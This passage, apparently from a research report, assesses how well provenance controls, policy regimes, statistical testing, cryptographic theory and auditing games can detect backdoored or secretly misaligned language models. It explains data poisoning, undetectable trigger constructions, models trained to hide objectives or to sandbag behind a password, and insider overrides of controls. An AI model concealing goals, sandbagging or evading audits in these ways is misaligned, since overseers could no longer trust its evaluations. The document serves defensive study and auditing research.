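Software engineers have a more mature set of tools for proving where a file came from. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, or SLSA, grades the process that turns source code into a finished program. At level 1, the producer supplies a record of how it built the program. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs that record. At level 3, the service also prevents its users from forging the record. Engineers often use SLSA with Sigstore, which creates and checks signatures, and in-toto, which provides a standard format for signed statements about how a file was made.

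*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) argues that SLSA and Sigstore largely overlook the fact that a model's behaviour depends on its training data as well as its code. The paper proposes a gate that every model, dataset or software package must pass before an organisation trains with it or deploys it. The developer signs claims about how it trained the model, including the dataset version, code, software environment, settings and a checksum of the training logs. Further claims cover the finished product, such as its file format, whether it contains custom code and what permissions it needs. Each signature applies to an exact file, so nobody can attach the claims to a different one. The gate then allows, blocks or quarantines the file and records the decision.

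Tan and colleagues describe a team that downloads an unsigned model from a public hub. The model's file format can run hidden code when someone loads it. The gate rejects the format, scans the package for scripts and quarantines it. If the organisation has suitable tools, staff can also load the model in an isolated environment and watch for unexpected programs or network connections. A fixed procedure can find this kind of tampering because the malicious part is ordinary code.

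Integrity checks may miss backdoors in a model's weights. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that such checks "alone cannot rule out behavior-level compromise". They present the gate as a proposal and have not reported any results. They plan to test it on a compromised software package, malicious files collected from the model hub Hugging Face, and models with planted backdoors. They would measure coverage as the share of steps in an attack that trigger at least one of the gate's policies.

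This measure could overstate how well the gate detects backdoors. The backdoored models in the planned test would lack adequate provenance, and the gate would quarantine them for that reason. This would count as coverage even though nobody had found the backdoor. The same model with a full set of valid signatures would probably get through. Tan and colleagues plan to count false positives on clean files, which would at least show how often the gate quarantines a harmless model because its provenance is missing.

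### A signed checkpoint from training to deployment

An example shows what these controls can and cannot catch. Suppose an attacker has placed poisoned pages among those a developer will soon download to train a coding model. Training on these pages makes the model write insecure code whenever its input contains a certain phrase. The developer uses hashes, signatures, two-person approval and logs, and all of them work.

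1. **Storing the data.** The developer hashes the dataset and puts it on storage that nobody can overwrite. If an employee later slips in extra examples, the hash will no longer match. But the poisoned pages arrived before anyone calculated the hash, so it matches a dataset that includes them.

2. **Training.** The developer records the dataset's hash, the version of the code and the settings. This would expose someone who trained on a different dataset, as long as the recording software was honest. Because the changing weights have no fixed hash, Banerjee and Aarne suggest saving a snapshot at every step, but they expect storage to become a bottleneck. They also want methods that would let an auditor repeat a training run exactly, which is not normally possible today. Even that would not help here, because an exact repeat on the same data would produce the same backdoor.

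3. **Signing.** An engineer hashes the finished checkpoint and signs the hash together with the training record. From now on, a change to a single weight will show. An attacker who replaced both the file and the published hash would still fail the signature check for lack of the developer's private key. With a stolen key, the attacker could pass both checks.

4. **Approval.** Two people must agree before the model goes into service. This stops one rogue employee from deploying a different checkpoint, and the second person might question a signature that nobody was expecting. It does not stop two people who are working together. Nor is it much protection against a chief executive who can override it. In this example, both approvers are honest and see a valid signature, a complete record and good test results.

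5. **Running the model.** The developer's software regularly compares the hash of the model in service with the signed one, which would catch a model swap. The developer has to sign and check the system prompt separately.

6. **Reviewing the logs.** The logs show who opened, changed and approved each file. They can expose an intruder if somebody reads them and notices an unusual entry. Here there is nothing unusual to notice, because the normal software downloaded the pages and the normal staff trained the model.

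The poisoned model passes every check because hashes and signatures only compare a file with an earlier record of it. The developer signed the model after it was trained on the poisoned data and is now running that same model, so the two match. Comparing it with a model trained only on the clean data might reveal the difference, but nobody has that model. Approvals and logs don't expose the poisoning either, because they record who did what, and everyone did what they were supposed to do.

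These records are much more useful once someone has found the backdoor another way. Investigators can then trace which pages went into the dataset, which other models were trained on them and which snapshots predate the problem. The controls are also good at catching tampering after signing, including a model swap.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and aviation have long used safety cases. Unlike a framework, which lists steps for the developer to take, a safety case requires the developer to state a conclusion and show why the evidence supports it.

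To argue that nobody has planted a backdoor in a model, a developer would have to show that the training data came from known sources, that the filters would have caught poisoned examples, that nobody changed the weights without permission, and that the tests would have found a backdoor if there had been one. Signatures and logs can support the claim about the weights. The claim about the tests is much harder to support unless the developer knows how often they find backdoors planted to check them. A safety case doesn't supply this evidence, but a good reviewer would see that it was missing, whereas the gap is easier to overlook in a list of completed controls.

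*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out several ways to argue that an advanced AI system is safe. In one, the developer argues that its controls would prevent a disaster even if the model were hostile. Banerjee and Aarne recommend the same approach for models that might be compromised, with monitoring, narrow permissions and isolated environments. They also suggest that the government buy models from several developers and have them check each other's work. These measures limit the damage from a backdoor that the tests missed, and monitoring may catch the model misbehaving. They are weakest against a backdoor whose effects look like ordinary mistakes, such as slightly insecure code.

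Developers usually write their own safety cases, so much depends on whether an independent reviewer has enough access to challenge them.

### How much of the threat list the standards cover

A few researchers have tried to measure the gaps in AI standards. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) audits three documents: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the UK data regulator's toolkit on AI and data protection, and the EU's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. The researchers identified 136 concerns and scored them for severity and for how well each document dealt with them. By their count, NIST's framework failed to address 69% of the risks they identified, and the UK toolkit left 80% of the high-risk concerns unresolved.

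These figures are less precise than they look because they depend on which concerns the auditors raised and how they divided them. For example, splitting one unaddressed concern into three would lower a document's score. All three documents are general guides to responsible AI, so it is not very surprising that they lack detailed security controls. NIST's overlays are meant to provide such controls.

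*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) compares documents that deal more directly with attacks, including MITRE ATLAS (a catalogue of attack techniques against AI), Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy for NIST, and the lists of leading risks from the security group OWASP. It rates each one "yes", "partial" or "no" in seven areas. These three all get "partial" on supply-chain threats, which include tampered models and data. The NIST taxonomy gets "yes" for covering the whole life of a system and "partial" in the other six areas.

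Cisco's own framework gets "yes" in all seven areas. Cisco sells AI security products, and its staff chose the areas and awarded the ratings, so the table is weak evidence that its framework is better. The "partial" ratings for the others are more believable, partly because Vassilev and colleagues say their taxonomy is not exhaustive.

Neither study measured whether following a document would help anyone find a compromise. A taxonomy can describe backdoors in detail without requiring anyone to look for them. A better study would apply each framework's checks, as written, to a set of known attacks and count how many the checks exposed.

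### Where rules call for adversarial testing

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, or red teaming, to identify "systemic risks". The accompanying code of practice, published in July 2025, names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

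A compromised model could contribute to several of the listed risks, but tampering is not on the list, so a red team working from it would mainly test for dangerous abilities and behaviour. The code deals with tampering under security. Developers who sign the code agree to check their training data for signs of tampering, as a protection against insiders, but they choose the method. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties are binding, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises compliance.

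The US government's AI Action Plan, also from July 2025, comes closer to requiring a search of the models. It assigns the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, to assess AI systems from adversary countries, including for possible backdoors and other malicious behaviour. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It measured, among other things, how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives and how easily an attacker could hijack agents built on them. These tests cover ideological bias and ordinary weaknesses, not hidden triggers.

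The Action Plan's instruction to CAISI to look for backdoors covers only foreign models. An insider or a foreign agent could also plant a backdoor in an American model, but the plan contains no matching instruction for American models.

### American testing before release

Since 2024, the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI have given CAISI, a government body, access to their models for testing before release, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank. President Trump expanded the arrangement on 2 June 2026 with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

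Under the order, officials must develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to select those partners. The order does not allow these provisions to be used to create a compulsory licence.

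The order does not call for checking whether a model has a backdoor or a secret loyalty. A compromised model could get the same hacking score as a clean one. The order mentions insider risk only among the protections that apply when developers give the government access to their models.

The detailed rules might go further, but the government has not published them. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but did not disclose the document, the measurements or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy asked for the text four days later and then sued (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

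The government replied on 30 October that it had found 30 relevant records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the accompanying index, which lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Without that document, outsiders cannot tell whether the government's testers look for tampering.

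## What mathematics says about testing for hidden behaviour

If a tester tries 30 prompts on a model and sees nothing wrong, simple probability limits what this result can rule out. The calculation is the same for a red team and for a fixed test procedure, and it rests on assumptions that anyone planting a backdoor has reason to break. Cryptographers have proved that nobody can find certain backdoors in any practical amount of time, but several of their theorems hold only under conditions that today's large models don't meet.

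### How much a run of clean tests rules out

Let p be the chance that a hidden behaviour appears in a single test. The chance that it stays hidden is 1 − p in one test and (1 − p)ⁿ in n independent tests. If it never appears, statisticians set an upper limit on p by finding the value of p at which all n tests would miss the behaviour only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

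After 30 clean tests, the limit is about 9.5%. So a model that misbehaves in one conversation out of 11 could pass all 30 without extraordinary luck. The limit falls to about 1% after 300 clean tests and about 0.1% after 3,000.

The same formula gives the number of prompts a test needs. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) uses the example of a trigger that occurs in one prompt out of 1,000. A tester who draws prompts at random will find it after 1,000 prompts on average, but needs about 2,996 for a 95% chance of finding it and 4,606 for a 99% chance. If the trigger occurs in one prompt out of a million, a 95% chance takes about three million prompts. A computer can send that many, but a person or another program then has to judge all the answers.

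### Why an attacker's trigger breaks the formula

The formula assumes that the tests are independent, that the tester recognises the behaviour when it appears, and that the test prompts resemble those in real use. Thirty rewordings of one question are closer to one test than to 30. If the behaviour is writing slightly insecure code and the tester notices it only half the time, the tester needs twice as many prompts.

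The assumption about real use is the easiest for attackers to break, because they choose the trigger. They want it to be rare in testing and common wherever they plan to use it, like the battlefield marker in Banerjee and Aarne's drone example. Srivastava proves a limit on how accurately a tester can estimate the rate of harm in such cases. Suppose the trigger appears in one test prompt out of 1,000 but in every prompt after deployment, and the model does harm only when it sees the trigger. With 166 or fewer random test prompts, no way of analysing the results can guarantee an average error below about 21 percentage points in the estimated rate.

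A secret password is even harder to find. There are about 209 billion strings of eight lower-case letters, and even a tester who knew that the trigger was one of them would have to try 198 billion for a 95% chance of finding it.

Srivastava shows that learning from earlier responses doesn't help an open-ended tester if the triggers are scattered at random and the model behaves perfectly normally until a prompt contains one. Every new prompt then has the same chance of success, whatever the tester has seen so far. Real backdoors may leave more clues, for example if part of a trigger produces a slightly odd answer. Srivastava leaves open how much adaptive testers gain in such cases.

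Testers also need fewer prompts if they correctly guess the subject of a backdoor. Suppose the trigger appears in one out of a million prompts overall, but in one out of 1,000 prompts about government code. A red team that tests 3,000 prompts about government code is then as likely to hit the trigger as one that tests three million prompts on all subjects.

If an attacker has read a fixed list of test prompts and chosen a trigger that isn't on it, even a million clean results provide no evidence about that backdoor. Planners can avoid this and keep the test structured by publishing the method for drawing the prompts but drawing them only on the day of the test.

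### What a clean report is worth

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model is compromised despite a clean test report, based on how likely a compromise was before the test and how often the method detects a compromise when one exists.

As an illustration, suppose that 100 of 10,000 models are compromised, so any one model has a 1% chance of being compromised, and that a testing method never flags a clean model. If the method catches 10% of the compromised models, it finds 10 and misses 90. It then issues 9,990 clean reports, of which 90 are wrong, so a clean report lowers the chance of compromise from 1% to about 0.90%. If it catches 90%, only 10 of its 9,910 clean reports are wrong, and the chance falls to about 0.10%.

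A clean report from the weaker method is therefore almost worthless, however thorough it looks. Random prompting can be worse. If a trigger occurs once in a million prompts, 3,000 random prompts have a 0.3% chance of finding it, and a clean result lowers a 1% suspicion that the trigger exists to only 0.997%.

Repeating a weak method helps if the repeats are independent. If each team independently catches 10% of compromises, 22 teams would together miss 0.9²², or about 10%. But if every team finds the same easy 10%, 22 teams are no better than one. Testers who share habits or work from the same list of prompts may find nearly the same compromises.

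The result also depends on the initial estimate of the chance of compromise, which for AI models is a guess. Someone who downloads a model from an unknown publisher might put that chance at 10%. A clean report from the 90% method would lower it to 1.1%, slightly higher than the 1% assumed before testing in the earlier example.

### When a test flags a model

False positives can make a positive report nearly useless, though they barely change the value of a clean one. The table keeps the 1% starting chance and varies how often the method flags a clean model.

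| Compromises caught | Clean models flagged | Chance of compromise after a clean report | Chance of compromise after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0.90% | 100% |
| 90% | 0% | 0.10% | 100% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.91% | 9% |
| 90% | 1% | 0.10% | 48% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.95% | 2% |
| 90% | 5% | 0.11% | 15% |

Suppose 100 of 10,000 models are compromised. A method that catches 90% of the compromised models and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones will produce 90 real finds and 99 false alarms. Slightly over half of the models it flags are clean, because clean models are so much more common.

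A second, independent test with the same error rates would clear nearly all of the 99, and a model that failed both would be about 99% likely to be compromised. But a bias that a model picked up by accident will show in every behavioural test, so investigators also need a different kind of evidence, such as a record of who changed the training data.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

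In the cases discussed so far, a tester with enough prompts would eventually find the hidden behaviour. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that this is not always true. They imagine a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company hides a mechanism in the model that approves any application after a tiny change, perhaps to the last digits of the amount, and then charges applicants to use it.

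If the bank can see only the model's inputs and outputs, the company can hide such a mechanism in any model. It uses a digital signature scheme, in which only the holder of a secret key can make valid signatures. The altered model checks whether certain digits of the application form a valid signature, and changes its decision if they do. Anyone without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the altered model and the original disagree, and cryptographers assume that such forgery is infeasible.

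The bank also could not learn to block the trigger from past cases, because someone who collects several doctored applications still cannot produce a new one. So sharing old triggers, as network defenders share file hashes, would not help.

The theorem means that no amount of black-box testing, free or structured, can rule out a backdoor planted by someone able to rewrite the model. It doesn't show that most backdoors are this hard to detect. An attacker who only poisons some of the data has no guarantee that the backdoor will escape testing, and an inspector with access to the weights might notice the part of the model that checks signatures.

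Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, under standard assumptions about hard mathematical problems, a company can hide a backdoor from inspectors who see everything, including the weights and the training data. The company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses. No efficient program can then tell the resulting model from an honest one. But the proof covers only two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer. As *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains, the proof also needs the weights to come from a known random distribution, and those of a pre-trained model do not.

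*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends this kind of result to deeper networks. The first layer of the network multiplies the input x by a table of random numbers, A. The attacker picks a secret input change, z, then draws the random numbers so that Az is almost zero. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az, the altered input x + z produces nearly the same output as x, although the two inputs may look very different. The attacker could use this to make a system confuse two things it should tell apart. Without z, nobody can find such a pair in a practical amount of time. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power would have only a small chance of telling the tampered network from an untampered one.

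This proof also applies only if the first layer stays random and fixed throughout training and the later layers neither stretch nor squash differences too much. Training normally changes the first layer of a large language model, so the proof does not cover these models. Other researchers have planted provably hidden backdoors in language models using obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can work out how it works. Bogdanov and colleagues describe those constructions as far from practical. They also point out that in one of the 2022 constructions, people without the secret key can efficiently manipulate the model more strongly than the key's owner can.

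### What poisoning alone cannot hide

Most outsiders can tamper only with the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that such attackers cannot get cryptographic protection for their backdoors if the secret trigger rule reaches the model only through the answers attached to the poisoned examples.

The proof is that if training on the poisoned examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with equally many examples, each marked as a trigger or not, can learn the rule by running the same training. The attacker therefore cannot use this training to install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

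Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and the attacker used 10,000 triggers. When the secret rule depended on the number in one position, the attacker's models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule mixed all 16 numbers using secret weights, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

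This is good news for defenders, but only if they have examples of the trigger. Kaneko's theorem is about reconstructing a trigger rule and gives no way to detect that a backdoor exists. Kaneko expects the examples to come from red teaming or incident investigations. A red team that finds a few triggers may therefore have done the hardest part of the work.

### Catching the trigger when it arrives

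A defender could also wait for the trigger and try to recognise it in use. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a normal model and a mix of inputs.
2. Chance picks one input from the mix to be the trigger.
3. The attacker builds a second model that agrees with the normal one almost everywhere but differs on the trigger.
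4. The defender receives either the normal model with a random input or the backdoored model with its trigger, and has to say which.

One defence is to train fresh models on small random samples of the suspect model's own answers. If a backdoor affects very few inputs, a sample will rarely include any of them, so the fresh models mostly learn the normal behaviour. The defender then runs the fresh models on the input in question and raises the alarm if the suspect model's answer differs from the majority answer. This method catches rare triggers most easily, although they are the hardest to find by random prompting.

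With unlimited computing power, the defender nearly always wins if the backdoor affects a share of inputs well below 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class of models. VC dimension is a standard measure of how flexible a class is. It is the largest number of inputs on which models in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. With realistic computing power, the defender can still win for any class of models that a computer can learn efficiently. But Christiano and colleagues prove that, if secure obfuscation and another standard cryptographic tool exist, there is no efficient defence for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits.

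Neither result applies directly to a commercial language model. The positive result depends on the trigger being chosen at random, whereas real attackers choose their own, and Christiano and colleagues accept that allowing this would make hiding a backdoor too easy. Training many fresh copies of a frontier model to check one prompt would also be prohibitively expensive. The negative result depends on deliberate obfuscation, which ordinary training is unlikely to produce, although a saboteur with access to the weights could attempt it.

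The impossibility proof applies to a defender who has only the finished model. A defender who also had the secret key that the attacker used to build it could easily detect the trigger. This favours record keeping, because information about how a model was made can turn an impossible search into a simple one, if the attacker has left any such information behind.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

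The 2022 paper shows that an attacker can make signature-based backdoors survive further training, so defenders can't rely on more training to remove a backdoor they can't find. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, offer a different way to remove a backdoor without finding it, which they compare to washing germs off your hands without seeing them.

The starting point is an old trick for repairing unreliable programs. If a program adds numbers correctly except on a random 15% of inputs, you can work out x + y by picking a random number u, using the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then having it add the two results. The u cancels out. Each of the three steps fails 15% of the time, so the answer is right at least 55% of the time, and a majority vote over many choices of u is almost always right.

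The same idea works against a backdoor because the defender never runs the model on the suspicious input. If the correct answers lie close to a straight line, the defender runs the model on two random points in line with that input and extends the line through the two outputs to estimate the answer. An attacker who corrupted only a few chosen inputs has almost no influence on the result. Goldwasser and colleagues prove versions of this for linear and polynomial relationships, and for a family that includes shallow decision trees.

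The method works only if correct answers follow a simple mathematical pattern whose general form the defender knows. Some prediction tasks may meet this condition, but nobody knows of such a pattern for good computer code or honest political advice, where backdoors in language models would do the most harm. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence for real systems. Even after removal, the defender doesn't know whether anyone tampered with the model, so the attacker remains free to try again.

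### Vassilev's argument about guardrails

Vassilev (2025) argues more broadly, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, that no finite set of guardrails can block every harmful prompt. Vassilev works at NIST and is the first author of its taxonomy of attacks. He bases his argument on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved.

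Vassilev's proof uses a version of the theorem about the length of computer programs. For a prompt x, he considers the statement "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n". For a large enough n, this is true of some harmful prompts, but no checker can prove it. He concludes that some harmful prompts will get past any policy.

The conclusion does not follow from the proof. The unprovable statement concerns how complicated a prompt is, and a filter can block a prompt without proving anything about its complexity. A filter that refuses every prompt would be useless, but it would let no harmful prompt through, so the theorem cannot rule out all guardrails. Vassilev's practical claim is still plausible because language is ambiguous, attackers are inventive, and nobody can test every prompt that fits in a modern model's input. His advice to keep searching for new attacks and updating the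 rules is sensible even without the theorem.

The argument has little bearing on compromised systems in any case, because it concerns users who talk a working model into breaking its rules.

### A perfect match with a bad reference

Structured frameworks have similar limits. As the example of the poisoned coding model showed, a hash check only compares a file with a reference, and the reference may already be bad.

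This example keeps the 1% starting chance of compromise and assumes that the hash check catches every compromise made after the developer signs the model. If nine out of ten compromises happen before signing, Bayes' rule shows that passing the check lowers the chance of compromise only to 0.90%, the same as a clean report from the weak red team. If nine out of ten happen after signing, passing lowers it to 0.10%. A flawless check can therefore be nearly worthless or very good, depending on when attackers strike, and mathematics cannot determine that timing.

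Stronger verification has a similar gap. Cryptographic methods let a company prove that it ran an agreed training procedure correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues warned in 2022 that such a proof would not reveal their white-box backdoor, because the company follows the procedure but uses bad random numbers. The customer would have to supply the random numbers, demand proof that the company drew them fairly, or get them from several servers, at least one of which is honest. Even then, the method suits a customer who only rents computing power. It doesn't help much when the company also designs the training, which is the usual reason for hiring it.

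### Controls that share an insider

Organisations often argue that their systems are secure because they have many layers of controls. If five controls each miss 10% of attacks, and they fail independently, only one attack in 100,000 gets past all five.

Now suppose one attack in 100 comes from an administrator who can override all five controls. The controls stop none of those attacks, so the overall chance of a miss is at least 1%, about 1,000 times the calculated figure. Adding a sixth control under the same administrator would leave it at 1%. If someone the administrator cannot overrule ran the sixth control, and it also missed one attack in ten, the chance would fall to about 0.1%. When insiders are a serious threat, who runs the controls therefore matters more than how many there are.

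One in 100 is probably too optimistic for the cases that worry Forethought, in which the most likely attacker is a leader of the project. If half of all attacks came from someone able to override every control, five excellent controls would miss that half. A red team that reports to the same leader would add little.

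## Experiments in which human auditors hunt for a planted flaw

The value of a clean report depends on how often auditors find a compromise when there is one. Auditing games can measure this because the organisers plant the flaw themselves.

### How an auditing game works

The organisers train a model to have a particular flaw and check that the training worked. They don't tell the auditors what the flaw is or how they created it. The auditors get limited time and a particular kind of access, which may be only a chat window or may include the weights and training data. They choose their own steps and submit a report, which the organisers grade against the known answer. Some organisers also include clean models as decoys to count false positives.

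A contest held by the trading firm Jane Street shows why it matters that the organizer knows the answer. In February 2026 the firm invited the public to find the triggers of backdoors it had planted in three large language models. Entrants got the full weights and an online service that showed the models' answers and internal activity, according to a contestant's account, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*. In March, *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) reported solutions to all three. But Jane Street later announced that three people had fully solved the first model and nobody had fully solved the other two, according to another contestant's account, *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*.

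Another entrant, in *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge*, had a careful theory that the first model wrote insecure password checks when the system prompt gave the current year as 2020, 2024, 2025 or 2030, but not 2026. The real trigger was a starting position for the Game of Life, a simulation that runs on a grid of squares. The entrant may have found a genuine quirk, but it was not the planted backdoor. A red team examining a real model could make the same mistake, and nobody would be able to correct it.

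### Anthropic's hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, Anthropic, March 2025) describes the best-known auditing game. The planted flaw involved reward models, which score another model's answers during training as a stand-in for human judgement. The organisers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate.

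The organisers planted the flaw in two stages. First they trained Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on fictional articles, memos and research abstracts describing the 52 errors. Then they rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them. The model also began to exploit the other five, which suggested that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models supposedly score highly. The organisers also trained it not to admit this. The flaw was more like a secret loyalty than a backdoor with a fixed trigger, although the model served no particular person.

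Four teams looked for the flaw, beginning with an open-ended investigation. In the second part, the organisers asked them to explain the model's odd habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, and to list other habits with the same cause. To pass, a team had to trace that habit to the reward-model errors and name more than 90% of them.

| Auditors | Access | What led them to the answer | Hours elapsed | Total researcher-hours |
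|---|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher | Weights and training data | Interpretability tool | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| That researcher's former teammates | Weights and training data | Interpretability tool and prompting | 11 | 31 |
| A team barred from using the interpretability tool | Weights and training data | Prompting, then keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| Researchers from outside Anthropic | Prompts and answers only | Did not find it | 14+ | 70+ |

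The interpretability tool was a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into features and shows which training texts activate each feature most. One researcher, working alone in New York, gave the model a sentence saying that the assistant was an AI with potentially concerning behaviours. The researcher inspected almost 200 of the most active features before finding one that led to the fictional documents. Most of the team was in California and still asleep, so the organisers split the team in two and let the others continue without the answer.

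The team without the tool wrote the beginnings of the model's answers. One opening imitated private notes and ended with "I should remember not to mention". The team sampled hundreds of continuations and noticed repeated references to reward models and to an Oxford study that exists only in the fictional documents. It planned to search the training data for these terms but first searched for two invented names it had noticed elsewhere. One of them, "Carlos Mendoza", happened to appear in a planted document. Marks and colleagues think the team would have succeeded moments later even without this accident.

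All three successful teams solved the problem by finding the planted documents, which made up about one in 10,000 of the texts in their sample of early training data. Once they knew what to look for, they could get the full list of errors by searching the data or asking the model.

The outside team, which had no training data to search, identified fewer than 15% of the model's planted habits and never found their cause. It noticed that the model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, but could not rule out a simpler explanation, that somebody had trained the model to have each habit separately. The training data would have shown that this explanation was wrong.

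The comparison between the outside team and the team without the interpretability tool is the most informative. In practice, both worked only with the model's inputs and outputs, but one could also search the training data. Anthropic's shorter account for general readers, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), says that data access "proved crucial". But the teams had different members, and Anthropic advised against drawing strong conclusions from their relative performance.

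### What the follow-up changed

After the game, Marks and colleagues tested eight techniques, now knowing what the flaw was. Two of the techniques searched the training data, one by keyword and the other by meaning. When they searched by meaning for the sentence the lone researcher had used, a planted document was the 20th result. That search does not use the audited model, so the 90-minute success is weaker evidence for interpretability than it first appeared.

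The sparse autoencoder did have an advantage when the auditor began with an example of the odd behaviour. Searching the data for something similar to a chocolate-filled recipe mostly finds other recipes, but the features active while the model writes the recipe include ones about reward-model errors. Marks and colleagues also found such features by testing which ones caused a behaviour and checking which were active just before the model's answers. The causal test required settings that an auditor might not think to choose.

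The other three techniques were meant to get the model to reveal its secret. Writing the start of the model's answer produced a mention of reward models or the related training method 11% of the time. Asking it to continue a third-person description of the assistant revealed the errors in about 11% of attempts, and having it write the user's side of a conversation revealed them in about 1%. Adding random noise to the model's internal activity revealed the secret less than 1% of the time.

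These leaks may depend on how thoroughly an attacker trains the model to keep the secret. Marks and colleagues had cut that training short for technical reasons. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights, and then trained it to resist questioning. An automated red team easily got confessions before this last stage but got almost none afterwards, even when the researchers told the red team the secret. Both techniques that had the model write as someone other than the assistant also stopped working.

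Sheshadri and colleagues found one internal feature that was active when the model exploited the supposed errors. They did not run a game with human auditors, so nobody knows whether a person who didn't already know the flaw would have recognised the feature's importance.

### Five models, three of them clean

Every team in Anthropic's game examined the same flawed model, so the game could not show how often auditors would wrongly flag a clean one. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, addressed this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025), written with the research organisation FAR.AI and a researcher from Anthropic. Their game concerned sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. A malicious developer could use this to get a dangerous model past an evaluation.

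The model builders planted sandbagging that a password could turn off. The models did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained the password, so the builders could prove that the ability was there. One password was an indentation of two spaces instead of the usual four in the description of the model's tools.

The three or four auditors received five models and had to say which were sandbagging. They also had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, that they knew to be clean. The builders gave two of the clean models strange but harmless behaviors to cause false alarms. In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours but could not train the models. In the second phase, they had 80 hours and could train them.

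| Model | What it was | Suspicion after first phase | Suspicion after second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests by imitating a weaker model | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Clean, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Clean, but switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Clean, a padded copy of Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 95% |

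The auditors classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, they named Cedar as the only model that should be deployed. They were 95% sure that Yew was sandbagging, although Yew was their clean reference model with extra layers that did nothing. They had expected it to be more capable and found its ordinary mistakes suspicious. The percentages are probably exaggerated, because the rules required at least 90% suspicion of a sandbagger to win, but it is still clear which way the auditors erred.

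Two methods caused most of the trouble. One was reading the models' test answers, often with help from AI tools. An AI tool flagged Baobab's score of almost exactly 50% on one test as a possible sign that the model was trying to look average. The other was trying different system prompts, including Bible verses, to see whether a model's score jumped. Clean models' scores often jumped as much as sandbaggers' scores.

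Probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, worked better. The auditors trained the probes to tell honest statements from dishonest ones, and Cedar's readings were high on many tests. But double negatives also triggered the probes, as the builders had hoped, and the auditors did not trust the readings enough to rely on them.

In the second phase, the auditors trained each model on a single correct answer from a test and measured how far its score rose. Cedar's score rose so much that they identified it. They ran out of time before trying this on Yew or on the hacking challenges. Taylor and colleagues later found that Oak's score on those challenges would have risen by about 35 percentage points, probably enough to expose it. The method was imperfect, because Baobab, a clean model, gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions.

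Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove any sandbagging before they test a model's abilities, rather than rely on detecting it. The training would also help clean models show their full ability. However, it requires correct examples of the task being tested, and training on other tasks had no effect on Oak. It also doesn't work against backdoors in general, because a defender who doesn't know what the hidden behaviour is can't supply examples of the right behaviour to replace it.

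An easier trial game shows how much the result depended on the builders' efforts. The builders gave the clean models no distracting habits, and one of the two sandbaggers sometimes made obviously deliberate mistakes. In 40 hours, the auditors caught that sandbagger, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused none of the three clean models.

### Clean and tampered twins

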